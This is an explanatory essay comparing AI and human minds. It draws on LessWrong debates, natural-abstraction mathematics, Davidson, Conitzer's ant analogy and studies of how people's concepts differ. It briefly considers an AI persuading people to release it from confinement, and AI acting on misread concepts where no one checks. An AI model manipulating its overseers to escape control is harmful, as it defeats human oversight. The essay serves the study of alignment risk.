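# Are AI minds different enough from human minds to cause serious value misalignment? A comparison with the differences between people

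## The question and the terms it uses

Value misalignment is a difference between two agents' values that leads one of them to act in ways the other would strongly reject. AI safety researchers mostly use the term for a gap between an AI system and the people it affects. People are also misaligned with one another, sometimes badly, and still mostly coexist. But AI systems develop through a very different process from human brains, so they may differ from people more than people differ from one another. Researchers disagree about whether that extra difference would make a powerful AI dangerous, even one that sincerely tried to follow its instructions.

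The question took this form in June 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post. On June 10 the researcher John Wentworth published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, in which he tried to find the smallest change to his own beliefs that would turn them into Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for years that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone. Wentworth guessed that they disagree about the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that very different minds learning about the same world arrive at largely the same concepts. He thought Yudkowsky rejects it and expects AI to think in concepts foreign to ours, at least where it matters. He cited as evidence a 2022 list of dangers in which Yudkowsky had called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale." Wentworth added that he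 would be just as pessimistic if the hypothesis turned out to be false.

Yudkowsky answered a day later, in milder terms than he had used in 2022. He expected an AI's concepts to overlap somewhat with ours for things like electrons, less for concepts that involve action, and less still for those that involve facts about the mind doing the thinking. Separately, he worried that today's training methods may be unable to reliably give an AI whatever goal its builders choose, even one that translates neatly into the AI's concepts. He guessed that this worry was the bigger source of disagreement. Wentworth replied that he shared it, so the disagreement probably lay elsewhere.

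The discussion then moved to differences between people. Two random humans also have different brains, and they attach somewhat different concepts to a phrase like "be helpful." Suppose one gives orders to the other, who is far more powerful and honestly carries them out as he understands them. One reader thought this would not doom the person giving the orders, because human brains share more or less the same design. On this view, serious misalignment between people should appear only in odd cases, such as between a person with brain damage and a genius, or with someone whose genes leave them unable to suffer. Another case might be an uploaded person, whose brain runs as a computer simulation, if the simulation was imperfect and quirks of the hardware affected their thinking.

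Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had left OpenAI that spring, saw that if people differ a little, unusual people more and AI systems more still, the disagreement is about degree. He asked, "So, how much difference is too much then?" He also asked what the case was that AI systems are over the line. The reply was that our intuitions about kindness and reciprocity evolved for dealing with other humans, so we have no particular reason to trust them when we think about AI. This removes one source of comfort but doesn't show how big the difference is.

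### Concepts, ontologies and values

A mind architecture is the built-in design of a mind: its parts, how they connect, how it learns, and the drives it starts with. In humans, this includes the rough layout of the brain, the way connections between neurons strengthen with experience, and drives such as hunger and pain. Any two people share nearly all of this design.

An internal concept is a category that a mind uses in its own thinking, and it may differ from what another mind means by the same word. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of a couple with a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce. A priest might say the two were never married, while a neighbor would say they were married but no longer are, even though both speak fluent English and know the same facts about the couple.

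In this literature, "ontology" means the full set of internal concepts a mind uses to describe the world. Wentworth illustrated it with a deliberately extreme case, an AI that models everything directly as quantum fields. Humans appear in that model as patterns in the fields, and the AI could predict what sounds they would make in reply to any question, but nothing in its reasoning corresponds to "person" or "promise." Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build such a system. He used the example to argue that a system could be extremely capable, and even hold a conversation, without thinking in human terms.

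David Jilk, another commenter, pointed out that an AI with a wholly foreign ontology couldn't use human science because it couldn't understand our books or equations. It would have to rediscover physics by experiment, perhaps over decades, and people could unplug it in the meantime. The quantum-field AI avoids this problem only because it has an impossible amount of computing power. A completely foreign ontology seems implausible for a system that learns from human writing. The more serious possibility is a partial mismatch, where the system's ontology is good enough for chemistry and conversation but wrong about something important.

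An agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake or treats as binding on its actions. They are distinct from its knowledge of what others want. An actor can play a serial killer convincingly without any urge to kill, and an AI could likewise have an excellent model of human kindness without being kind. One participant in the thread expected advanced AI to represent human values quite explicitly, since predicting people well requires knowing what they want, but he saw no reason to think the AI's own values would resemble them.

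### How a language model comes to have concepts

A language model begins as a network of billions of numerical connections, set at random. In pretraining, engineers feed it enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, and train it to predict the next word or fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the connections slightly to make the right answers more likely. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts, and much about how people argue and what they care about, because all of this helps it predict what they write. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models rate its responses, and reinforce the habits that earn high ratings. In addition, they reward it for succeeding at tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. Nobody writes concepts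 into the network by hand at any stage, and nobody can simply look up which concepts it has learned.

Natural selection shaped the genes that guide the brain's development, and a newborn already has drives. It learns through its body, from touch and sight long before words, and from the people who feed and correct it. By its early teens, a child has heard perhaps a hundred million words, a small fraction of what a large language model is trained on. The model has never needed to eat or keep a friend. But people produced nearly everything it first learned from, and that gave it a broader sample of human thought than any infant gets.

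### Misunderstanding and disobedience

An AI might do something terrible because it ignores its instructions, or because it follows them faithfully but understands them differently from the person who gave them. The LessWrong question about two random humans explicitly excludes disobedience, and so does the comparison between AI minds and human minds.

Suppose the owners of a company tell a powerful AI to optimize the business in a way they would accept after long deliberation. A disobedient AI pursues something else. An obedient AI with different concepts tries to follow the instruction, but it draws the boundaries of "the company" and "accept" slightly differently than the owners do. Nobody notices the difference in familiar situations. It causes trouble when the AI finds an option that nobody had imagined, which fits the AI's concept of "accept" but would horrify the owners.

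One participant in the thread thought the AI could easily avoid this by predicting what a human would say if asked whether something counts as the company, and going by that. Another replied that this works as long as a real person's answers can prove the AI wrong. Once the AI is acting where no one is checking, "what the owners would accept" refers to a judgment that no one will ever make. The AI then has to rely on its own learned model of the owners, which matched them during training but may not match them now.

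A third reader objected that this is just the ordinary problem of generalization, which engineers already test for by checking the system against data held back from training. He also thought a person could always be present. He's right that it is a problem of generalization, but held-back data usually resembles the training data, and the worrying cases resemble neither. Having a person present would help more, at least with decisions slow and simple enough for a person to judge.

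The two failures can look identical from the outside, but they call for different remedies. Someone who has misunderstood an order will usually stop when the boss looks alarmed. An AI that had only misunderstood might do the same, unless it had also misunderstood what it means to be corrected.

### The argument in four premises

The worry behind the thread comes down to four premises:

1. AI systems differ from people more than people differ from one another.
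2. The difference reaches the concepts on which values depend.
3. Beyond some size, such a difference is disastrous in a very powerful agent.
4. AI systems lie beyond that size.

Someone can accept any of these and doubt the next, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Researchers can partly measure whether AI systems differ more from people than people differ from each other by giving the same test to many people and many models and comparing the answers. The comparison needs a human-to-human baseline, which is how much people agree with each other on that test. If two people sort a set of borderline cases the same way only 70 percent of the time, a model that agrees with each of them 70 percent of the time is, by this measure, no more different from them than they are from each other.

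The other evidence on this premise comes from how each kind of mind develops. The dispute is over how much a mind's design matters compared with what it learns from. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), argued that the main architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates is probably scale, and that deep learning systems also improve more through scaling than through changes of design. If so, specialized parts matter less than one might think, and training on human text could bring a model's concepts much closer to human ones. But Pope also describes human learning as specialized for problems like those our ancestors faced, and a language model has no such history. Those who expect a large gap rely on that kind of difference, because human plans reflect human biology as well as culture, and text conveys the culture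 much more directly than the biology.

Overall similarity is the wrong measure for the second premise, because a model might match people almost perfectly on animals, tools and chemical elements and still go wrong on "consent." The useful evidence comes from looking inside models, testing them on unfamiliar moral cases, and analyzing the concepts themselves, some of which may depend on the mind that holds them. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, analyzes concepts of this kind in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He wants definitions of "manipulation" and "respect for preferences" that hold up when an AI looks for loopholes and survive an ontological crisis, in which an agent revises its picture of the world so deeply that the terms of its goals no longer refer to anything. But as his title suggests, these notions seem simple only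 within a muddled human picture of the world, which includes our intuitions about free will. They might be missing from an AI's picture of the world if that picture were more accurate.

History bears on the third premise, as does theory about what happens when an agent optimizes slightly wrong values very hard. The claim that the results would be terrible is called value fragility. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis writes that people whose values differ only a little are often bitter enemies, and he points to heresies and to political factions that outsiders can hardly tell apart. He adds that peoples whose cultures grew up in isolation have often failed to see each other as human. These cases show that a small difference can be enough for bloodshed, but they are a selection of the worst. Far more people with different creeds and politics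 have lived next door to each other without killing anyone. The size of a disagreement seems to predict violence rather poorly, and it would help to know how much depended on who held power and who could resist.

The remaining premise, which Kokotajlo was asking about, is that AI systems are past the danger point. Showing this would require measuring the AI-to-human difference and the danger point on the same scale, and no such scale exists. The argument also depends on where the danger point is. If two ordinary people already differ by enough to pass it, then giving unlimited power to almost any stranger would be a catastrophe for everyone else. Some people would accept that, but then the danger comes mainly from the power, and AI's difference from humans adds little to it. If the danger point is higher than ordinary human differences, that difference matters a great deal, and the argument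 needs evidence that AI systems are different enough to pass it.

Today's models are the obvious place to look for that evidence, but people disagree about how much we can learn from them. Ruthenis's title gives his answer for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Wentworth guessed in the thread that the systems to worry about were still about one breakthrough away, comparable to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If he was right, we are measuring a predecessor of those systems, and how much the results carry over depends on whether the next design also learns most of what it knows from people.

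## Which concepts depend on the mind that holds them

In his answer to Wentworth, Yudkowsky ranks concepts by how much they depend on the mind that uses them. Concepts for predicting nature, such as "electron," depend on it least. Any mind that wants to predict what a battery will do has reason to form something like this concept, because electrons behave the same way whoever is watching. Concepts about possible actions depend more on the mind. Stools, rockers and airplane seats are all chairs because one person can sit on each of them. A mind with no body might predict the motion of every chair without ever grouping them together.

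Reflective concepts are at the top, because their boundaries depend on facts about the mind that holds them. His example is "easy to understand." The same page of algebra is easy for an engineer and impossible for a small child. He thinks most people miss this because they treat easiness as a property of the page. He expects an AI's concepts to diverge from ours more at each step up, and at the top it might have no counterpart to ours. An AI that never experiences effort could sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, or by whether it can predict them. He allows that "easy to understand" may be general enough for an AI to have a matching concept. But he counts human values as heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, so his grading implies that the largest differences would be in the concepts where they would do the most harm.

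Yudkowsky had been much bleaker in *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 list that Wentworth cited, published by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded. He wrote that the contents of GPT-3, an early large language model, were very likely so alien that nothing in them would translate well into human thinking. Martin Randall, a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, compared this passage with Yudkowsky's 2024 comment and asked whether the differences are pervasive or depend on the kind of concept. It's hard to tell how far Yudkowsky had changed his mind, because the 2024 comment was a quick reply and he introduced the 2022 list as a poorly organized set of rants that he wasn't particularly happy with. Finding a humanlike concept of a tree inside a model would count against the 2022 claim, but the graded 2024 claim predicts it. Randall also noticed that people differ from each other in this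 graded way. For example, a deaf person's concept of an electron will match a hearing person's more closely than their concepts of what one can do in a given place will.

### Electron, marriage, effort and pain

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from a University of Chicago group that studies existential risk, nearly reverses Yudkowsky's order, in which "electron" seems the safest of these concepts. It argues that concepts of everyday objects will probably not change as AI improves, because there may be no better way to tell dogs from other animals than by the features we already use. The ancient Greeks had much the same idea of a dog as we do, but physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times since then. An AI far better at physics than we are might replace "electron" with a concept we would struggle to understand.

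Both orderings could be right, since Yudkowsky ranks concepts by how much they depend on their holder and the essay ranks them by how much room they have for improvement. Divergence through improvement seems less dangerous, because a better theory of matter still has to agree with the old one about every battery anyone has tested, and a translator can start from those shared results. The essay does describe a dangerous case, an ontological crisis in which an AI with safety rules about human beings stops believing that human beings exist.

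"Marriage" is ambiguous but not reflective. A participant in the LessWrong thread listed it with "apple" and "gluon" as non-reflective. Randall disagreed because a priest and a neighbor classify the couple with the Catholic annulment differently. But the priest and the neighbor disagree because they apply different rules, one based on church law and the other on ceremonies and court records. A stranger could look all of this up without knowing anything about either man's mind. If the two men split the word into "married under canon law" and "married under state law," they would agree about every couple. "Easy to understand" can't be split into meanings that don't depend on a mind, because someone always has to do the understanding. Which meaning of "marriage" a person treats as the real one does still depend on what they care about.

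Marriage does depend on minds in another way, since no marriages would exist if nobody recognized them. The Chicago essay compares this to chess. A piece of wood becomes a pawn only when people adopt the rules, and nobody would invent the concept of a pawn without first wanting a game. But an AI that has read the rules can use the concept perfectly well. Most human institutions seem similar, in that a foreign mind would be unlikely to invent them but could learn them fairly easily.

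"Effort" is harder to classify. For people it is a feeling of strain that grows with tiredness and boredom. One reader in the thread suggested that where a human thinks about the willpower a task needs, an AI might think about power consumption or computing threads. Yudkowsky may go too far when he says an AI has no such thing as effort, because any mind with limited resources has to ration something, and today's reasoning models already use more computation on some problems than on others. But the tasks that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for machines. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is miserable for a person and trivial for a computer, while carrying a full cup across a cluttered room is roughly the reverse. An AI that planned someone's day around what is easy for an AI would plan it badly. It would do far better with the concept of "effort for humans," which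 it can learn from what people complain about and put off.

Another participant thought that every reflective concept becomes an ordinary one once you name the person it refers to. "Easy for a twelve-year-old who reads well" describes a part of the world, just as "electron" does. If that's right, the remaining risk is substitution. "Easy" on its own leaves out whom the thing is easy for, so a mind unlike ours could take it to mean "easy for me" without anyone noticing.

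An AI can learn part of the concept of "pain" in the same way, because injuries, nerve signals and what people say about them are all out in the world to study. But the concept also covers how pain feels, and people often extend it to new cases by imagining themselves as the other creature. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers an AI that is far more intelligent than we are but has no access to what it is like to be human. He compares it to a color scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it's like to see red.

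Such an AI would agree with us that a broken leg hurts. It might disagree about whether a lobster feels pain, but people disagree about that too, and some people who have never felt pain use the word competently. "Pain" matters more here than "effort" because people want to avoid pain for its own sake. Someone in the thread doubted that human values are especially reflective, and the reply was that many of them concern our own states, such as pain and delight, or our control over our own futures. By contrast, a robot that only wants less blue stuff in the universe has a goal that barely refers to the robot itself.

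### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The hypothesis claims that in most systems, only a short summary of the details matters to things far away. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. The hypothesis also claims that many different kinds of mind will find these summaries, and that the summaries are largely the concepts people already have words for. Children offer some evidence that humans find them. They learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the likely meanings before hearing the word.

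In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth imagines the hypothesis failing so badly that no faithful translation of human concepts fits inside the AI. Its builders then can't give it human values or get it to follow instructions reliably, because nothing in it corresponds to what they are trying to specify. If it happened to want humans around, it would preserve whatever fit its own concept of humans, and it might replace us with something that takes fewer resources to keep. Researchers looking inside it would find rough correlations that fail in new situations. Wentworth thinks a 99 percent chance of doom would be reasonable in that world. The one exception he mentions is corrigibility, if that turned out to be a natural enough concept for even a very alien mind to represent.

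He calls this story oversimplified. More realistically, he says, a translation would exist but would be very long in the AI's internal language, so instilling it would take very high precision. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10 to 20 percent.

Part of the question is mathematical. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them in completely different ways. Each agent's model contains a hidden variable, or latent, that accounts for everything connecting X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers, whatever Bob's happens to be. She gets it exactly when her latent, Λ, meets two conditions:

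- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions, one on the left and one on the right. You can work out the temperature from either region, and once you know it, knowing X₁ gives you almost no further help in predicting X₂. Suppose Bob is an alien with no word for temperature. He still has to account for why the right side is hot when the left side is. Whatever he uses must contain the temperature, perhaps mixed with other information, because the temperature is part of what the two regions share.

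Alice's guarantee requires her latent to be redundant, meaning that it can be read off either region alone. Bob could use the complete state of the left region as his latent, which trivially accounts for the connection between the regions. He must then be able to read Alice's latent off the left region alone. He could equally have chosen the right region, so he must be able to read it from there as well.

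The result also holds when the conditions are only nearly true. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. One batch usually predicts whether heads or tails came up more often in the other, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left over, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It follows that someone who knew the coin's bias could predict the majority in the first batch with no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

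This doesn't rule out reflective concepts as long as they are someone else's, since people are part of an AI's environment. Suppose that the longer a student stares at a page, the worse she explains it to a friend the next day. A model that accounts for this connection needs some variable close to how hard she found the page. But she may have been daydreaming, in which case the staring is weak evidence of difficulty, redundancy fails, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. We can't tell from the theorem whether "consent" is more like temperature or more like the difficulty of the page.

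The existing mathematics doesn't cover even concepts like cars and trees. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes them as more complicated structures that the researchers hope to build from natural latents. In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan separate the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of them. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if this description is wrong. They also criticize the research program's progress and its relevance to alignment.

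In an earlier discussion, Wentworth gave at least 85 percent odds that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions. He was less sure about human values, because they differ widely between cultures. An AI might therefore share our concept of a person but find no single natural concept of treating a person well.

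### Could a foreign mind do without our concepts?

Lucius Bushnaq, the participant who expected advanced AI to represent human values explicitly, argued that predicting people takes little computation if you treat them as if they pursue goals. He also thought, with less confidence, that a good predictor would represent the values people would arrive at after further thought. For example, as he watches a cousin grow up, he finds it useful to have some idea of what the cousin will come to value. He compared the problem to forecasting students' mistakes in mathematics, which is easier if you know the right answer. Similarly, people who try and mostly fail to say what they want are easier to predict if you understand what they are trying to say.

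Another participant objected that what people pursue in practice is often very different from what they call their values. Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would represent both, since what people believe about themselves affects what they do. The participant agreed that a superintelligent AI would understand all this, but thought that neither kind of value is coherent in circumstances very unlike our own. In that case, an AI could model our values perfectly and still be unable to determine what they imply in those circumstances.

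David Jilk's point that a wholly foreign mind couldn't use our science partly supports Bushnaq. His paper *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* argues that an AI able to sustain an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which it keeps making itself smarter, must have a faculty for concepts and language that works much like ours. In the thread, Jilk added that an AI with some grasp of human concepts could probably extend it until it understood our values as well as our science. If Yudkowsky's grading is right, the step from science to values is the weak one, because a chemistry textbook relies mostly on concepts Yudkowsky expects AI to share.

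However, a dangerous AI would probably have to deal with people as well as molecules. One commenter asked whether an AI without the concept "easy to understand" would be good at persuading someone to let it out of confinement, since it might use arguments too complex for anyone to follow. Manipulating people well seems to require a good model of what they find convincing. That makes a clever AI with no grasp of human minds less likely, but an AI that understands us well enough to manipulate us would still be worrying. Jilk also expects a superintelligence to question its own values and purposes.

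The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* makes a more general argument against the idea that some creatures might organize the world in a way that nobody could ever translate into our language. Davidson argues that to treat a creature's noises as statements, we have to work out what it means and what it believes at the same time, and we can only start by assuming that it is right about most of the obvious things around it. If we still couldn't interpret the noises on that assumption, we would have no reason to think they were a language. So we could never have good grounds for saying both that a creature speaks a language and that its concepts are wholly untranslatable.

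Partial failures of translation are more ordinary. In Davidson's example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl," a similar two-masted boat with the rear mast in a different place. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, we usually conclude that he uses "yawl" a little differently than we do. We can conclude this only because he agrees with us about so much else, including that there is a boat. Davidson thought there was no sharp line between a difference in concepts and a difference in opinion.

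This is a good argument against the possibility of an AI that talks to us but shares none of our concepts. It is much weaker against a partial mismatch. Interpretation needs only broad agreement, so an AI could agree with us about boats, weather and thousands of other things and still differ about consent.

Davidson's method also relies on what a speaker says and does. Wentworth imagines an AI that models everything as quantum fields. Its answers could translate perfectly even though nothing in its reasoning corresponds to the words. A follower of Davidson might say that the AI has the concepts anyway, because having them is a matter of talking and acting in the right pattern. But people have observed that pattern only in the situations where they have talked with the AI, and the fear is about what it does in other situations.

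### Having a concept, using it and caring about it

Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's comment about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't think with "easy to understand" the way we do, but wondered why that would be relevant. He wrote that an AI might well hold the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict humans, though we couldn't rely on our intuitions to know how it would use that concept. He thought people could still rely on such concepts for alignment, so long as they didn't expect the AI to care about them automatically.

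Having a concept is different from using it or caring about what it describes. An AI has the concept of human effort if it can sort cases as people would, uses the concept if its decisions depend on it, and cares about human effort if it wants to spare us trouble as an end in itself. A historian of religion may have a precise concept of sin and never consult it when deciding what to do. A con artist has an excellent concept of trust and uses it in every plan he makes, but he doesn't care about deserving people's trust. Bushnaq's argument is about having human values as concepts, and he didn't extend it to caring about them.

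*Why Care About Natural Latents?* treats this as an engineering problem. People cared about their friends and about cool-looking trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. An AI that is to pursue human goals therefore has to represent such things, and its own goals have to connect to that representation. It isn't enough for the AI to keep track of "quoted human concepts," meaning how people would classify things.

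An obedient agent can still do a lot with quoted concepts. A cook who isn't Jewish can prepare a kosher meal by following what a rabbi would say, and needs no personal interest in the rules beyond wanting to get the job right. But when an ingredient comes up that no rabbi has ruled on, the cook has to ask or guess.

Wentworth isn't very worried about this for the first uses he has in mind. He wants AI for hard science and engineering, such as running uploaded people, and usually doesn't imagine instructing it in natural language. That seems optimistic about what other people will ask for. They already give AI systems jobs that depend on what others would find acceptable, and they describe those jobs in ordinary words.

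Wentworth also now doubts that corrigibility is reflective. Researchers at MIRI proposed the goal in 2014. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains that the idea was to build AIs that reliably want to cooperate with their programmers even though they aren't yet perfectly aligned. Yudkowsky explains corrigibility in a very reflective way, in which an AI imagines that it is prone to errors and is building a second AI, then asks how it would want the second AI to behave when the first makes errors. Wentworth answers that the behavior itself might have a much plainer description.

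He gives the example of a baker who goes out for cocoa powder. The errand has unstated limits, such as not breaking the eggs or letting the oven melt on the way, because the cocoa is only useful if the cake still gets made. An AI that treated its goals as errands in someone else's project might behave much like a corrigible one.

Max Harms, who has written at length about corrigibility, agreed that the part of a mind pursuing a subgoal must let the rest of the mind stop or change it. Wentworth extends the idea to several chefs in a restaurant, but Harms points out that these chefs all work toward the same ends and have reason to be predictable and visible only to one another. If so, a very different mind might easily form the concept of doing a task for someone else, but that would not determine whom it works for.

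### Options that nobody has imagined

Conitzer thinks we could be in trouble even if an AI has our concepts, uses them as we do and cares about the things they refer to. His reason is that a superintelligent AI would have options that we could never have thought of and that our concepts fit badly. No human can give an example of such an option, so he imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants would want, judged by the ants' own concepts.

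In one of his stories, humans build bridges for the ant colonies and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans just continue these tasks, because the ants have no way to ask for medical research. In another, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters close to a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. The ants would think this worse than having no humans at all, but nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is. In a later story, scientists on many planets work to protect the ants, who stay on Earth in unchanged ant hills because the Ant Hill is sacred. Perhaps the ants would have liked to live on other planets if they could have understood what a planet is.

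In the last story, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would probably enjoy traveling close to the speed of light, because they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the question of what ants would want here has an answer, since ants that understood relativity would be very different from real ants.

The analogy may exaggerate the gap. If AI ends up only somewhat smarter than people, we could still contribute to its decisions with effort and some help. Conitzer finds it hard to be confident that the gap will be that small. Humans appeared only recently, so he sees little reason to think that we are near the limit of intelligence. People also still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics, a century after physicists developed it.

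The problem can also arise when concepts match perfectly. Suppose a machine makes an exact copy of a woman's husband, with all his memories. Two people could agree about every marriage in history, and their shared concept still wouldn't settle whether she is married to both men. Giving the same concept to an AI wouldn't settle it either. Somebody has to extend the concept, and a human judge would probably do so by thinking about promises, memory and jealousy. An AI might extend it in a different way that fits every past case just as well.

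"Marriage" becomes reflective in the case of the copied husband, because the answer depends on what the judge finds important. The priest and the neighbor could look up their answers, so the concept wasn't reflective for them. Two human judges might disagree about the copied husband too.

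## How much ordinary people differ in concepts and values

Two judges who disagree about a copied husband still have a lot in common. There is an argument from genetics that they must, and Yudkowsky has used it to explain why an AI could be stranger to us than any human.

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) try to explain how every person can be genetically unique and yet share one human nature. Their answer depends on complex adaptations, systems like the eye whose many parts work together at a job that helped our ancestors reproduce. Building one takes many genes. Sexual reproduction shuffles each parent's genes and passes on half, so if the genes for such a system varied much between people, almost no child would get a complete set. The system can last only if nearly everyone carries the genes for it. Tooby and Cosmides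 apply this argument to the mind too, and conclude that people inherit the same basic mental machinery.

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with numbers in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Suppose a system needs six genes and one person in ten carries each of them. The chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, which is too rare for natural selection to favor the combination. Complex systems must therefore evolve one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself, and once nearly everyone has it, a gene B that depends on A can spread too.

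He concludes that Einstein must have had very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot. As evidence, he cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits found in every known society, such as telling stories and making promises. He allows one exception, sex, because men and women can face opposite selection pressures and neither form ever drives out the other.

A day later he published *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, which pictures every possible mind as a point on an enormous map, with all of humanity inside one tiny dot. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. His main point was that we should distrust any claim about what all minds would do. If a mind's design fits in a trillion bits, there are about two to the trillionth power possible designs, and any one of them could make such a claim false.

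### What the argument leaves open

The genetic argument limits how much people's mental parts can differ, but it puts much weaker limits on how those parts are set. Two people can have the same machinery for fear even if one of them is afraid of nearly everything. Tooby and Cosmides accept this. They think inherited differences between people are mostly differences of degree within shared mechanisms, and that many are side effects of other advantages, such as being biochemically unlike your neighbors when parasites are adapting to them. Twin studies can estimate how much of the variation is inherited.

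The same psychological machinery can also produce very different results in different surroundings. A female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on what she eats as a larva. Tooby and Cosmides therefore distinguish a person's innate psychology, which they think is nearly universal, from the personality and behavior it produces in a particular life. Human values belong largely to the second category. The first commenter on Yudkowsky's post said that people never argue about what they all share, so the remaining variation looks enormous to them.

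Other commenters attacked the argument itself. The genetics blogger Razib Khan suggested that several personality types might persist because each does best when it is rare. A cheat, for example, does well among trusting people and badly among other cheats, so selection could maintain a minority of cheats indefinitely. Yudkowsky had considered a single gene that switches between two complex designs, and asked why the better design wouldn't win. An advantage for the rarer type would answer that question, and sex then needn't be the only exception. Another commenter doubted the one-gene-at-a-time rule, arguing that if only 20 percent of people have gene A, a gene B that helps only those people gets a fifth of the usual benefit but can still spread if it doesn't harm everyone else.

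These objections show that complex personality types are possible, but not that humans have them. The examples in the comments, such as a gene linked to personality and the roughly 2 percent of people who can't recognize faces, are fairly weak evidence. Even if humans did come in a few inherited types, they would still be a small dot on Yudkowsky's map of possible minds.

There is also no agreed way to measure distances on the map of possible minds. A mechanical calculator and an electronic one share almost no parts but give the same answer to every sum, so whether they are far apart depends on whether we compare their designs or their answers. An AI trained on human writing might likewise be built very differently from us but have quite similar concepts. Counting possible minds doesn't help either, because nearly all of them are minds that nobody would ever build. Drawing humanity as a dot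 on the map supports the claim that an AI could differ from people more than people differ from each other. Showing that a particular AI does requires measurements, starting with how much people differ from each other.

### How many ideas of a penguin there are

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many versions of a common noun's meaning exist among Americans. The 1,799 participants, recruited online, each got one target word, either an animal such as "finch" or a politician such as "Richard Nixon." They answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" They saw every question twice, and each time they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

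When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 88 percent of the time, so they weren't picking at random. Different people agreed with each other only 50 percent of the time on average. That average is only a rough guide, because coin flips would also produce 50 percent agreement on questions with two possible answers, and because nearly everyone agreed on some questions.

The researchers then grouped people whose answers followed a similar pattern, using a statistical model that favors few groups. Before someone's answers are considered, they are likely to be placed in a group that is already large, and after 100 people the next person has only a 1 in 101 chance of starting a new one. The model adds groups when people's answers differ by more than their own inconsistency can explain. With about 100 people per word, the researchers found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and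 9 to 19 for each politician.

A sample of 100 will miss some rare versions, so the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest. If many species appear only once in a sample, there are probably more that nobody has caught yet. The basic formula is:

total ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

Here S is the number of groups in the sample, n is the number of people, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of groups with exactly one and exactly two members. For example, if 100 people fall into ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the formula adds about four more groups. The researchers used a refined version of this formula and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different versions.

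That number is less alarming than it sounds, because it doesn't show how people are spread among the versions. If there were ten ideas of a finch and 80 percent of people had the same one, two strangers would match at least 64 percent of the time. Marti and colleagues estimated the actual chance of a match at about 14 to 70 percent for the different animals and 13 to 33 percent for the politicians. So for most of these words, two strangers probably have different versions.

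In a second experiment, one thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about whether an adjective applies to an animal or a politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed over whether seals are graceful. The researchers acknowledge that the split might partly reflect different ideas of "graceful." They found 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians, close to the earlier numbers.

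*Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) found that some of the apparent differences in people's concepts of an animal, such as a seal, come from a general habit of mind. Most participants compared animals mainly by biological class, while others gave more weight to things like where an animal lives. In a group of 80 people, those who relied on category for animals also tended to do so for manufactured objects, for example by grouping a train with a motorcycle rather than with a platform. The correlation was 0.33, so the habit is real but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

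The experiments mostly detect differences in how people organize what they know about an animal, and those differences can be large even when people agree about which animals the word refers to. Someone who groups seals with penguins because both live in cold water presumably knows that a seal is a mammal, and would agree with everyone else about whether a photograph showed a seal. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* points out that nobody in the study confused penguins with albatrosses.

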